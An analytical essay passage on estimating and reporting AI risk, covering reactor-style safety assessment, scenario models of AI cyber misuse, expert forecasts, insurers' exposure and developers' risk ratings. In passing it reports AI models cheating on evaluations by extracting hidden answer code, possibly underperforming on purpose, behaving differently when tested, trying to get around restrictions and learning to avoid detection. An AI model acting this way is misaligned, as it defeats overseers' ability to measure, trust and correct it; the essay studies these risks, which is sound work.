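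The simplified reactor would not meet this requirement, because neither pump works if the pipe breaks and the power supply then fails. The engineers would have to give each pump its own power supply, despite the low calculated risk of 1 in 900,000. That protects the public even if the estimate for the power supply is badly wrong.

Unlike a rule about single failures, a fault tree covers the loss of both pumps, and it can also show which combination of failures contributes most to the risk. WASH-1400 found that a problem with a check valve was the largest contributor to core melts in one of the two reactors it studied. Lewis and colleagues report that plants with that problem had dealt with it by 1978.

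American regulators now use both probabilistic and deterministic approaches. According to a University of Idaho textbook, no nuclear facility in the country can get an operating licence without a comprehensive probabilistic assessment. A plant with a low calculated risk must still meet the deterministic requirements.

### Would the same combination work for AI?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds both approaches in all five. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and banks must show they could survive a severe recession that regulators specify. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines are watertight, doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence because nobody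 can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues recommend combining the two for advanced AI as well. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proofs of safety against them. They acknowledge that nobody can do this for current models. There is no complete list of credible accidents for general-purpose models, which can also find ways around safety rules and don't consist of parts that engineers can assess separately. They therefore call for more research on AI systems whose safety people can verify.

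The general recommendation is sound, but the demand for zero probability goes further than the evidence from the five industries supports. Passing a deterministic test shows only that a plant can cope with the listed cases, and Fukushima's tsunami was not among them. What counts as "deterministic" also varies a lot between industries. One of the cybersecurity examples is a scoring system that rates the severity of a software weakness but largely ignores the likelihood of an attack, which is much weaker than a reactor's pass-or-fail test.

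For now, deterministic requirements seem more useful for the equipment around a model than for the model itself. A developer can't prove that an agent will never try to attack an outside company, but it could require that no single misconfiguration can connect a test environment to the internet. Inspectors could check this without estimating how the agent behaves. Such a rule would have addressed the open connection behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, though it wouldn't help with agents that need internet access for their work.

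Probabilistic assessment is also harder to apply to AI than to reactors. The reactor safety study WASH-1400 could work backwards from melting fuel, because the location of the radioactivity was known and a large release required the fuel to melt. AI incidents have no single step common to all of them. Scenario models for AI use similar trees of possible steps, but they lack decades of failure data for those steps. Unlike a pump, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

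The biggest difference from AI is how fast the technology changes. Reactors run for decades, and the Shuttle kept the same basic design for 30 years, so engineers could apply the lessons of one failure to much the same machine. Even so, experts disagreed about which experience was relevant. Paté-Cornell calls the Navy's submarine reactors the best source of experience for designing the first nuclear power plants, while Lewis and colleagues doubted that 2,000 reactor-years of naval experience applied to commercial reactors.

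Developers replace frontier models within months, often before anyone has finished studying the incidents those models caused. WASH-1400 warned against applying its estimate to reactors in the year 2000, because later designs would be different and probably safer. A new AI model also differs from its predecessor, but it may be more dangerous, because it is more capable and people give it more tasks.

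## Scenario models and expert judgement

Risk modellers have no failure records for the steps that would lead to a new kind of AI incident, so they ask experts to estimate how likely each step is.

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published a detailed method for quantifying AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested it on the misuse of AI for cybercrime. They believe it could also work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

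### From a scenario to a distribution

The method starts with scenarios, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a type of attack. The categories for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep only a few that are plausible, resemble common past attacks and leave room for AI to help. They then split the risk in each scenario into four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

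If 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected harm is $50 million a year. To estimate the chance of success, the modellers break an attempt into steps that must all succeed, like one path through an event tree in reactor engineering. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one has succeeded.

For every factor, the modellers first estimate a baseline without AI from crime statistics and past cases. Experts then estimate how AI would change it, using benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as a guide. Typically, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if a given task were the hardest one its AI could reliably solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links test results to risk and lets the modellers update the estimate when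 a new AI model scores higher.

Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. The modellers fit a probability distribution to each final answer. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they use a distribution with this average:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

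Here a and b are the ends of the distribution and m is its most likely value. If the most likely number of attempts is 10, but it could be anywhere from 2 to 60, the average is 17.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the distributions. A computer draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies them, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. In each round it takes all the values from the same expert, because an expert who gives a high figure for one factor tends to give high figures for the others. Suppose one expert puts each of three steps at 50% and another puts each at 10%. Averaging their answers first would give 30% per step, or 2.7% for all three. Taking one expert at a time gives 12.5% half the time and 0.1% the other half, an average of 6.3%.

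### Three uncertain steps

Suppose an incident requires three steps, and the best guess for each is 10%. A deterministic model multiplies the best guesses and returns 0.1%.

But the experts are unsure of these guesses, and think the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 50%. If the three uncertainties are independent, a simulation gives results from 0.0008% to 12.5%, with an average of 0.9%. This is nearly nine times the 0.1% obtained by using 10% for every step, because high values raise the product by more than low values reduce it.

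Now suppose one unknown fact, such as how capable the AI is, determines the probability of each of the three steps. The probabilities are then all 2%, all 10% or all 50%, and the average probability that all three steps happen rises to 4.2%.

| Chance that all three steps occur | Share of results, independent | Share of results, shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% or less | 37% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 33% |
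| 0.5% | 22% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 11% | 0% |
| 12.5% | 4% | 33% |
| Average | 0.9% | 4.2% |

The median is 0.1% in both columns, the same as the deterministic figure. But the overall probability of the incident is the average, which the shared cause raises to 42 times the product of the best guesses.

Murray and colleagues can include a known shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a separate factor that affects several steps. Otherwise they mostly treat the factors as independent. As an example of a link they left out, they note that attacks with a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

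Their simulation also captures only uncertainty about the inputs, not the randomness in whether an attack happens. Suppose everyone knew for certain that a $10 billion attack had a 1% chance of happening each year. The simulation would return the expected loss of $100 million in every round, although the real loss would be zero in 99 years out of 100. This matters little for common crimes, whose total is fairly steady from year to year. For a rare catastrophe, modellers would need a second layer of simulation to draw whether the event happens. Murray and colleagues mention this option but left it out to keep their first version simple.

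### Nine models of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compared the expected annual loss under three conditions: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks.

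In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing. Expected losses were generally higher still with the hypothetical AI, and the estimates became more uncertain. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation is that AI tools of the time would have hindered skilled attackers. But part of the fall may come from the estimators' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 2 to 60, and the estimate with AI has a most likely value of 11 and a range of 8 to 14. The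 most likely value has risen by 10%, but the average has fallen from 17 to 11.

For eight of the nine scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. They had approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, so the group covered only ransomware attacks on small companies.

The researchers compared simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm per success were all 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the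 simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the results for eight of the nine scenarios depend on the simulated experts, whose estimates were lower.

The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate for an attacker with AI was a third of the baseline for an attacker without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. People who disagree with the rest of a group have reason to be less sure of themselves, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, which suggests that some of them judged their own uncertainty poorly.

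In a separate check of the baseline figures, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and three errors.

### Weak inputs and missing scenarios

When a model multiplies its inputs, the least certain one can account for most of the uncertainty in the result. Suppose experts know two inputs to within a factor of 2 and a third to within a factor of 100. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 111. Perfect knowledge of the first two inputs would reduce this only to 100, so further research should concentrate on the third.

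No factor stood out like this in the nine cyber models. However, all nine assume that benchmark results show what an AI can do. If testers failed to bring out the AI's full abilities, or it deliberately performed badly, every estimate would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other input once modellers include it.

A model also leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of. Modellers can add a "leak term" to allow for such routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the routes in a model add up to a 1% risk and the missing ones to 3%, the true risk is about four times the estimate, however carefully experts judged each step. Murray and colleagues also selected scenarios in a way that favours attacks that have been common in the past. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next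 12 months. That may be right for the total cost of cybercrime, but it is a risky assumption for catastrophes, as reactor analysts found with tsunamis.

The cyber models also assume that defenders don't strengthen their defences in response to AI, which could make the estimates too high. They include uncertainty around an average but not the chance of an extreme loss, so the estimates could be too low if a few huge attacks cause most of the damage.

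A long simulation can produce a precise-looking number even when its assumptions are wrong. In the three-step example with independent uncertainties, a million rounds would put the average within about 0.005 percentage points of 0.883%. If the steps actually shared a cause, the right answer would be 4.2%, and running more rounds would not reveal the error.

### Asking about the outcome directly

Some critics think scenario models are no more accurate than describing a new AI model to experts in detail and asking them how much damage it will do. Experts can then allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as very profitable attacks attracting many more attackers, or heavy losses making companies and governments respond. The critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit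 together, and the scenario model hides that disagreement because its organisers chose the structure.

The method's developers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to think about, and that research from the 1980s and 1990s suggests splitting a question improves the answers, though they admit this research may not apply to AI. They also argue that experts answering a broad question may be imagining quite different scenarios, so nobody can tell whether they really disagree. A detailed model also shows which steps contribute most to the risk, which helps defenders decide what to fix.

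The last reply is the strongest, but it supports building a model rather than trusting its total. The developers concede that combining the steps might lose the accuracy gained on each one. They haven't compared detailed models with direct estimates, mainly for lack of time and money, since one scenario with human experts costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks. They hope to use both methods and check the models against the direct estimates. A large gap would suggest that either the model or the experts had missed something important.

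Surveys about AI catastrophe ask about the outcome directly, and the answers vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of about 16%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group, asked about the narrower case in which this happens because humans can't control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference probably comes largely from the wording and people's preference for round numbers.

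The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for experts and for superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The figures below are their median estimates for the period up to 2100.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

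Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Both have since proved to have underestimated AI's abilities. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This suggests that the experts are somewhat better at predicting progress, but not necessarily at predicting catastrophe.

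The main argument against such numbers is that forecasters get no feedback on them. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of predictions that they can soon check, whereas nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Even humanity's survival until 2100 would be only weak evidence for one forecast over the other, because the median superforecaster gave it a probability of 99.6% and the median expert 97%. These estimates are useful as a record of how much informed people disagree. Forecasts of smaller incidents over the next year would test forecasters better, because people could soon score them.

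### Dark speculation

Asking experts directly won't uncover a missing scenario if they haven't thought of it either. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a regular process for inventing catastrophes and estimating their cost. The process is modelled on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

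For AI, one team would write a similarly detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, would estimate its probability and cost. The organisers would add this to their estimate of the total risk, publish the result and repeat the process with a new scenario, so that each round covers a catastrophe nobody had previously imagined.

Carpenter and colleagues model the losses as rare, large jumps that arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. Each jump causes a random loss Z. The total loss in a year has a mean of λ × E[Z] and a variance of λ × E[Z²]. This is the same calculation as for the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, with dollars in place of agents.

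An average of a thousand incidents a year, each costing $1 million, has an expected annual cost of $1 billion and a standard deviation of about $32 million. A $100 billion catastrophe that occurs on average once a century has the same expected annual cost, but its standard deviation is $10 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst misses by not speculating. If the imagined catastrophes have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, and an analyst who doesn't speculate accounts for only 30% of that, the analyst's estimate is $700 million too low. However, this calculation treats the underwriters' figures as correct. They acknowledge that underwriters can't check their estimates against real events, but they assume that the errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently overestimate the risk of vivid scenarios, each new scenario will add to the error.

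A scenario as specific as a bomb on one corner at one hour has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks. If two classes overlap, adding their risks counts some of the risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't imagined. Imagining scenarios seems more useful for finding gaps in a risk model than for producing a reliable estimate of total risk.

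### What insurers say about shared failures

Insurers already have to decide whether to cover AI, and they usually start with loss data from similar risks, the closest being cyber insurance. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study in which Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen compares AI and cyber risks. He finds that they overlap, but an AI system can cause losses without anyone attacking it. Many organisations also depend on the same few models, so one failure could affect them all. Reported cases in four databases grew by 30% to 62% a year, but Eling warns against treating this growth as an estimate of losses.

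Insurers seem to worry most about shared failures. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But they can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clients depend on one AI model and its failure causes every claim at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

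Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. Standard forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that an AI system can repeat one mistake across a company's whole customer base before anyone notices.

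Specialist cover exists but is small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the same market, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. It also says that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that don't mention it, so insurers have mostly not charged for the risk. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider these warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The $100 billion estimate also doesn't account for how likely a catastrophe is.

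The exclusions are better evidence that insurers can't estimate the correlation between AI losses than that they expect a catastrophe or a high average loss. AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so. An insurer can cover a frequent loss if it knows the rate and the claims are nearly independent, but it may refuse to cover a much less likely one if it can't tell how many clients would claim together.

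## How to report an estimate that rests on few cases

Regulators and insurers can use a very uncertain estimate if they know where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose a developer has released four frontier models and one of them had a serious incident. If the developer writes only that "the risk of a serious incident with our next model is 25%," readers won't know that the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%.

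A sound report would give the reader seven things. The right-hand column shows what this imaginary developer might put.

| What to report | This developer's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Definition of an incident | A model exceeds its authorised limits and does over $1 million of damage. There was one. Twelve copies of the model took part, and they count as one incident. |
| Exposure | Four models, each in service for a year and doing 50 million runs |
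| Independent units | Four at most. Two of the models share a pretraining run, so perhaps three. |
| Conditions | Ordinary customers, with safeguards on. An automatic monitor searched the logs once. |
| Interval | 1% to 81% per model, at 95% confidence |
| Model assumed | Every model has the same chance of an incident in its year, independently of the others, and the next model will be like them. |
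| What would change the figure | A fifth model without an incident would make it 20% (0.5% to 72%). Finding a missed incident in another of the four would make it 50% (7% to 93%). |

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. If the two related models count as one, the record is one in three and the interval widens to between 1% and 91%. The 25% also assumes that customers will use the next model about as much as the earlier ones. If they use it three times as much and incidents come from use, the chance of at least one incident rises to 53%.

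### What a regulator would do with each version

A regulator who sees only "25%" for a developer with one incident among four models will probably compare it with other figures. A rival with three models and no incidents could report 0% and look much safer. But if all seven models were equally risky, a single incident would still involve one of the first developer's models 57% of the time, because it has four of the seven.

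The regulator might also tell the developer to reduce the figure to 10%. The developer could do that by releasing six slightly altered versions of a model that has caused no trouble. This would change the record to one in ten without making the next model any safer.

With the sound version, the regulator can see that the record is too short to rank the two companies. The useful questions are then what caused the incident, whether the next model shares that cause, and whether anyone else has searched the logs. While waiting for answers, the regulator might limit use of the new model in its first months. But a developer that publishes the longer report looks less in control than a rival that confidently publishes one number, so regulators would probably have to require the same format from every developer.

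### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn wants analysts to report more than a probability. He represents the evidence for an event, the evidence against it and the ignorance as three numbers that add up to one. For example, if only three faces of a six-sided die are visible, one with a star and two blank, the numbers for rolling a star are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number (1/6), and plausibility is the first plus the third (4/6). To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3.

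He applies this to a group of people worried about AI who put the probability that it will cause human extinction by 2100 at 25%. They could have meant very different things by that.

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| Extinction, no ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Extinction, mostly ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

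Someone with the middle triplet thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while someone with the last one has almost no evidence either way. Lohn also shows that a group of sceptics, whose probability of extinction was 250 times lower than the worried group's, could in principle have had exactly the same belief as that group. The two groups would then disagree about the evidence against extinction and about how much they don't know. However, Lohn made up these triplets as illustrations, and nobody had asked either group for theirs.

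Bayesians reply that anyone who has to act needs a probability anyway. Suppose delaying a release costs $10 million and would prevent an incident that costs $100 million. The delay is worth it if the probability of the incident is above 10%. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], belief is far below 10% and plausibility is far above it. Whether or not a regulator orders the delay, they are acting as if the probability were on one side of 10%, even if they never write a number down.

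To get that number from a triplet, the regulator needs a rule for dividing the ignorance, and choosing a rule is as arbitrary as choosing a prior. Lohn's formula divides the ignorance in proportion to the evidence and gives 25%. Another well-known rule, from the statistician Philippe Smets, divides it equally and gives almost 50%. For the die, the two rules give 33% and 42%.

A triplet also loses information about which values in the gap are likely. For the developer with one incident in four models, a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior gives a 33% risk for the next model and a 19% chance that the underlying rate is above one half. A triplet can't include the 19% figure because it has only a single number for ignorance. But with so few cases, the Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started out expecting a rate of about 10% could end up with 14% from the same record.

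Combining experts' answers is harder still. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% confident in a catastrophe and another who is 20% confident. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, the combined belief drops to 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in what the experts meant. Lohn still considers the variety of rules, and their sometimes paradoxical results, an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities.

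He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those two questions seem more useful than the arithmetic built on them. Our developer would have to answer that it has little evidence either way about its next model.

### Three figures for one model

METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR could count those attempts in different ways, and it published the result of each.

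| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Both of the other estimates fall outside the interval for the standard method. Such an interval accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for uncertainty about what counts as success, which made a far bigger difference here. A developer deciding whether a near miss counts as an incident faces the same problem.

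METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion doesn't depend on choosing among the three. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR says OpenAI's review didn't change any conclusions. A report should also list a restriction like this among the conditions.

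Testers less often say in advance what would change their minds, but METR did. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, and said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

When the measurement has fewer problems, a simpler format works. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets.

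### "Low" and "very low"

Developers mostly describe catastrophic risk in words. Early in 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are weak evidence, however, if a dangerous model would have waited longer to act.

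Anthropic used "very low" to describe the risk that its models would automate research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. The rating may still be right. But readers can't tell from the words "very low" alone whether outsiders accept the argument behind them.

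A verbal rating such as "very low" also covers a range of risk levels. Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low, but higher than before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model, rated alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. If the rating stays the same while the risk rises, a reader who follows only the ratings will miss the increase.

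Risk ratings for successive models are not separate pieces of evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic starts from the "very low" rating it gave Claude Fable 5. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because the model was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. That is reasonable, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too.

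In August 2026 Anthropic raised its general risk rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the change reflects increased uncertainty after those incidents were disclosed. So the company raised its rating of the level of risk because it had become less sure of that level.

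An estimate of risk can reasonably rise because confidence in the evidence has fallen. Suppose you were sure that the probability of some disaster was 0.1%, and now think there is a 10% chance that it is really 5%. Your overall probability rises to about 0.6%, even though your best guess is still 0.1%. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found new danger or lost confidence in old evidence. The developer needs better safeguards in the first case and better tests in the second.

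Anthropic did separate the two for an unreleased model it calls Model 2. According to Axios, the company said it was less confident in this assessment than in those in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Ratings also need dates. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the August report covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic released Opus 5 nine days after that period ended.

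Some statements in the same system cards are much easier to interpret. For example, Anthropic found attempts by Opus 5 to get around restrictions, and similar cases, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure with a definition and a unit. To convert it into a number of events, a reader would also need the total number of monitored completions. If the total were a billion, 0.01% would be 100,000.

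### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

Ziosi and colleagues explain that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates given as a one-word score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. One open problem they list is how to present such estimates usefully without hiding the uncertainty.

Climate scientists have worked for longer than AI researchers on how to report uncertain estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its authors two scales. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Authors normally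 state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

Under that rule, our developer would report one incident in four models and low confidence in any forecast, without stating a likelihood for its next model. In August, Anthropic could have kept "very low" for the likelihood and lowered its stated confidence, if that is what it meant. The IPCC's scale would need more categories for low probabilities, though, because it calls both one in 200 and one in a million "exceptionally unlikely", and the difference matters greatly for a catastrophe.

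### How people read words and ranges

Defining probability words doesn't ensure that people read them as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers were consistently too close to 50%, with "very likely" read as a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as a higher one. They also varied with the volunteers' political views and their opinions on climate change. Putting the numerical range next to the word brought the answers closer to the official meaning and to each other. A later study by Budescu and colleagues, with over 10,000 people in 24 countries, found much the same.

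If people read developers' ratings in the same way, many will take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the developer has in mind, and they will differ a lot over how much higher. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI ratings. A developer that has a range in mind can easily fix the problem by printing the range after the word.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as communicators often fear. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one took place on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the statements of uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while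 numerical ranges reduced trust little.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to publish an interval, but the experiments used facts such as official statistics, which usually have modest margins of error. A developer that reports a range of 1% to 81% knows almost nothing about the risk, and so wide a range might make people doubt that it knows anything.

### Inaction or caution

Some people fear that wide intervals give companies and governments an excuse to wait, and there is some experimental support for this. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups of students play a game in which they could pay to avoid a shared catastrophe. The students mostly cooperated when they knew how much they had to contribute in total, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they didn't know this threshold, cooperation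 collapsed. AI developers don't know where their threshold is either, though a game for small stakes is only a rough guide to what companies or governments would do.

The opposite fear is that uncertainty causes too much alarm. Lohn expects that knowing little about AI could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead to more aggressive policy. He doesn't treat this as an objection to his method, but it would become one if officials read a plausibility of 99.7% as a forecast.

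Evidence from weather forecasting is more encouraging. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people play road managers who could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty for ice. People who got uncertainty estimates along with the temperature forecast trusted the forecast more, and they salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have. Combining the estimates with advice on what to do gave the best decisions. However, a regulator with four models can't learn nearly as much from experience as the players could from one night to the next.

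When a regulator uses the estimate, the outcome probably depends most on who has to prove what. If the regulator can intervene only when there is 95% confidence that a model's risk is above 10%, one incident in four models is far too little evidence, and the developer can carry on. The same record is also insufficient under a rule that allows release only when there is 95% confidence that the risk is below 10%, so the model stays unreleased. The developer would need 42 more models in a row without an incident to meet that standard, so in practice a rule that accepted only this kind of record would be a ban.

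The EU's Code of Practice takes a position between these. It requires developers to set limits on acceptable risk with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards, so greater uncertainty requires a wider margin. Developers can improve the tests and safeguards before the next release, unlike the number of past models.
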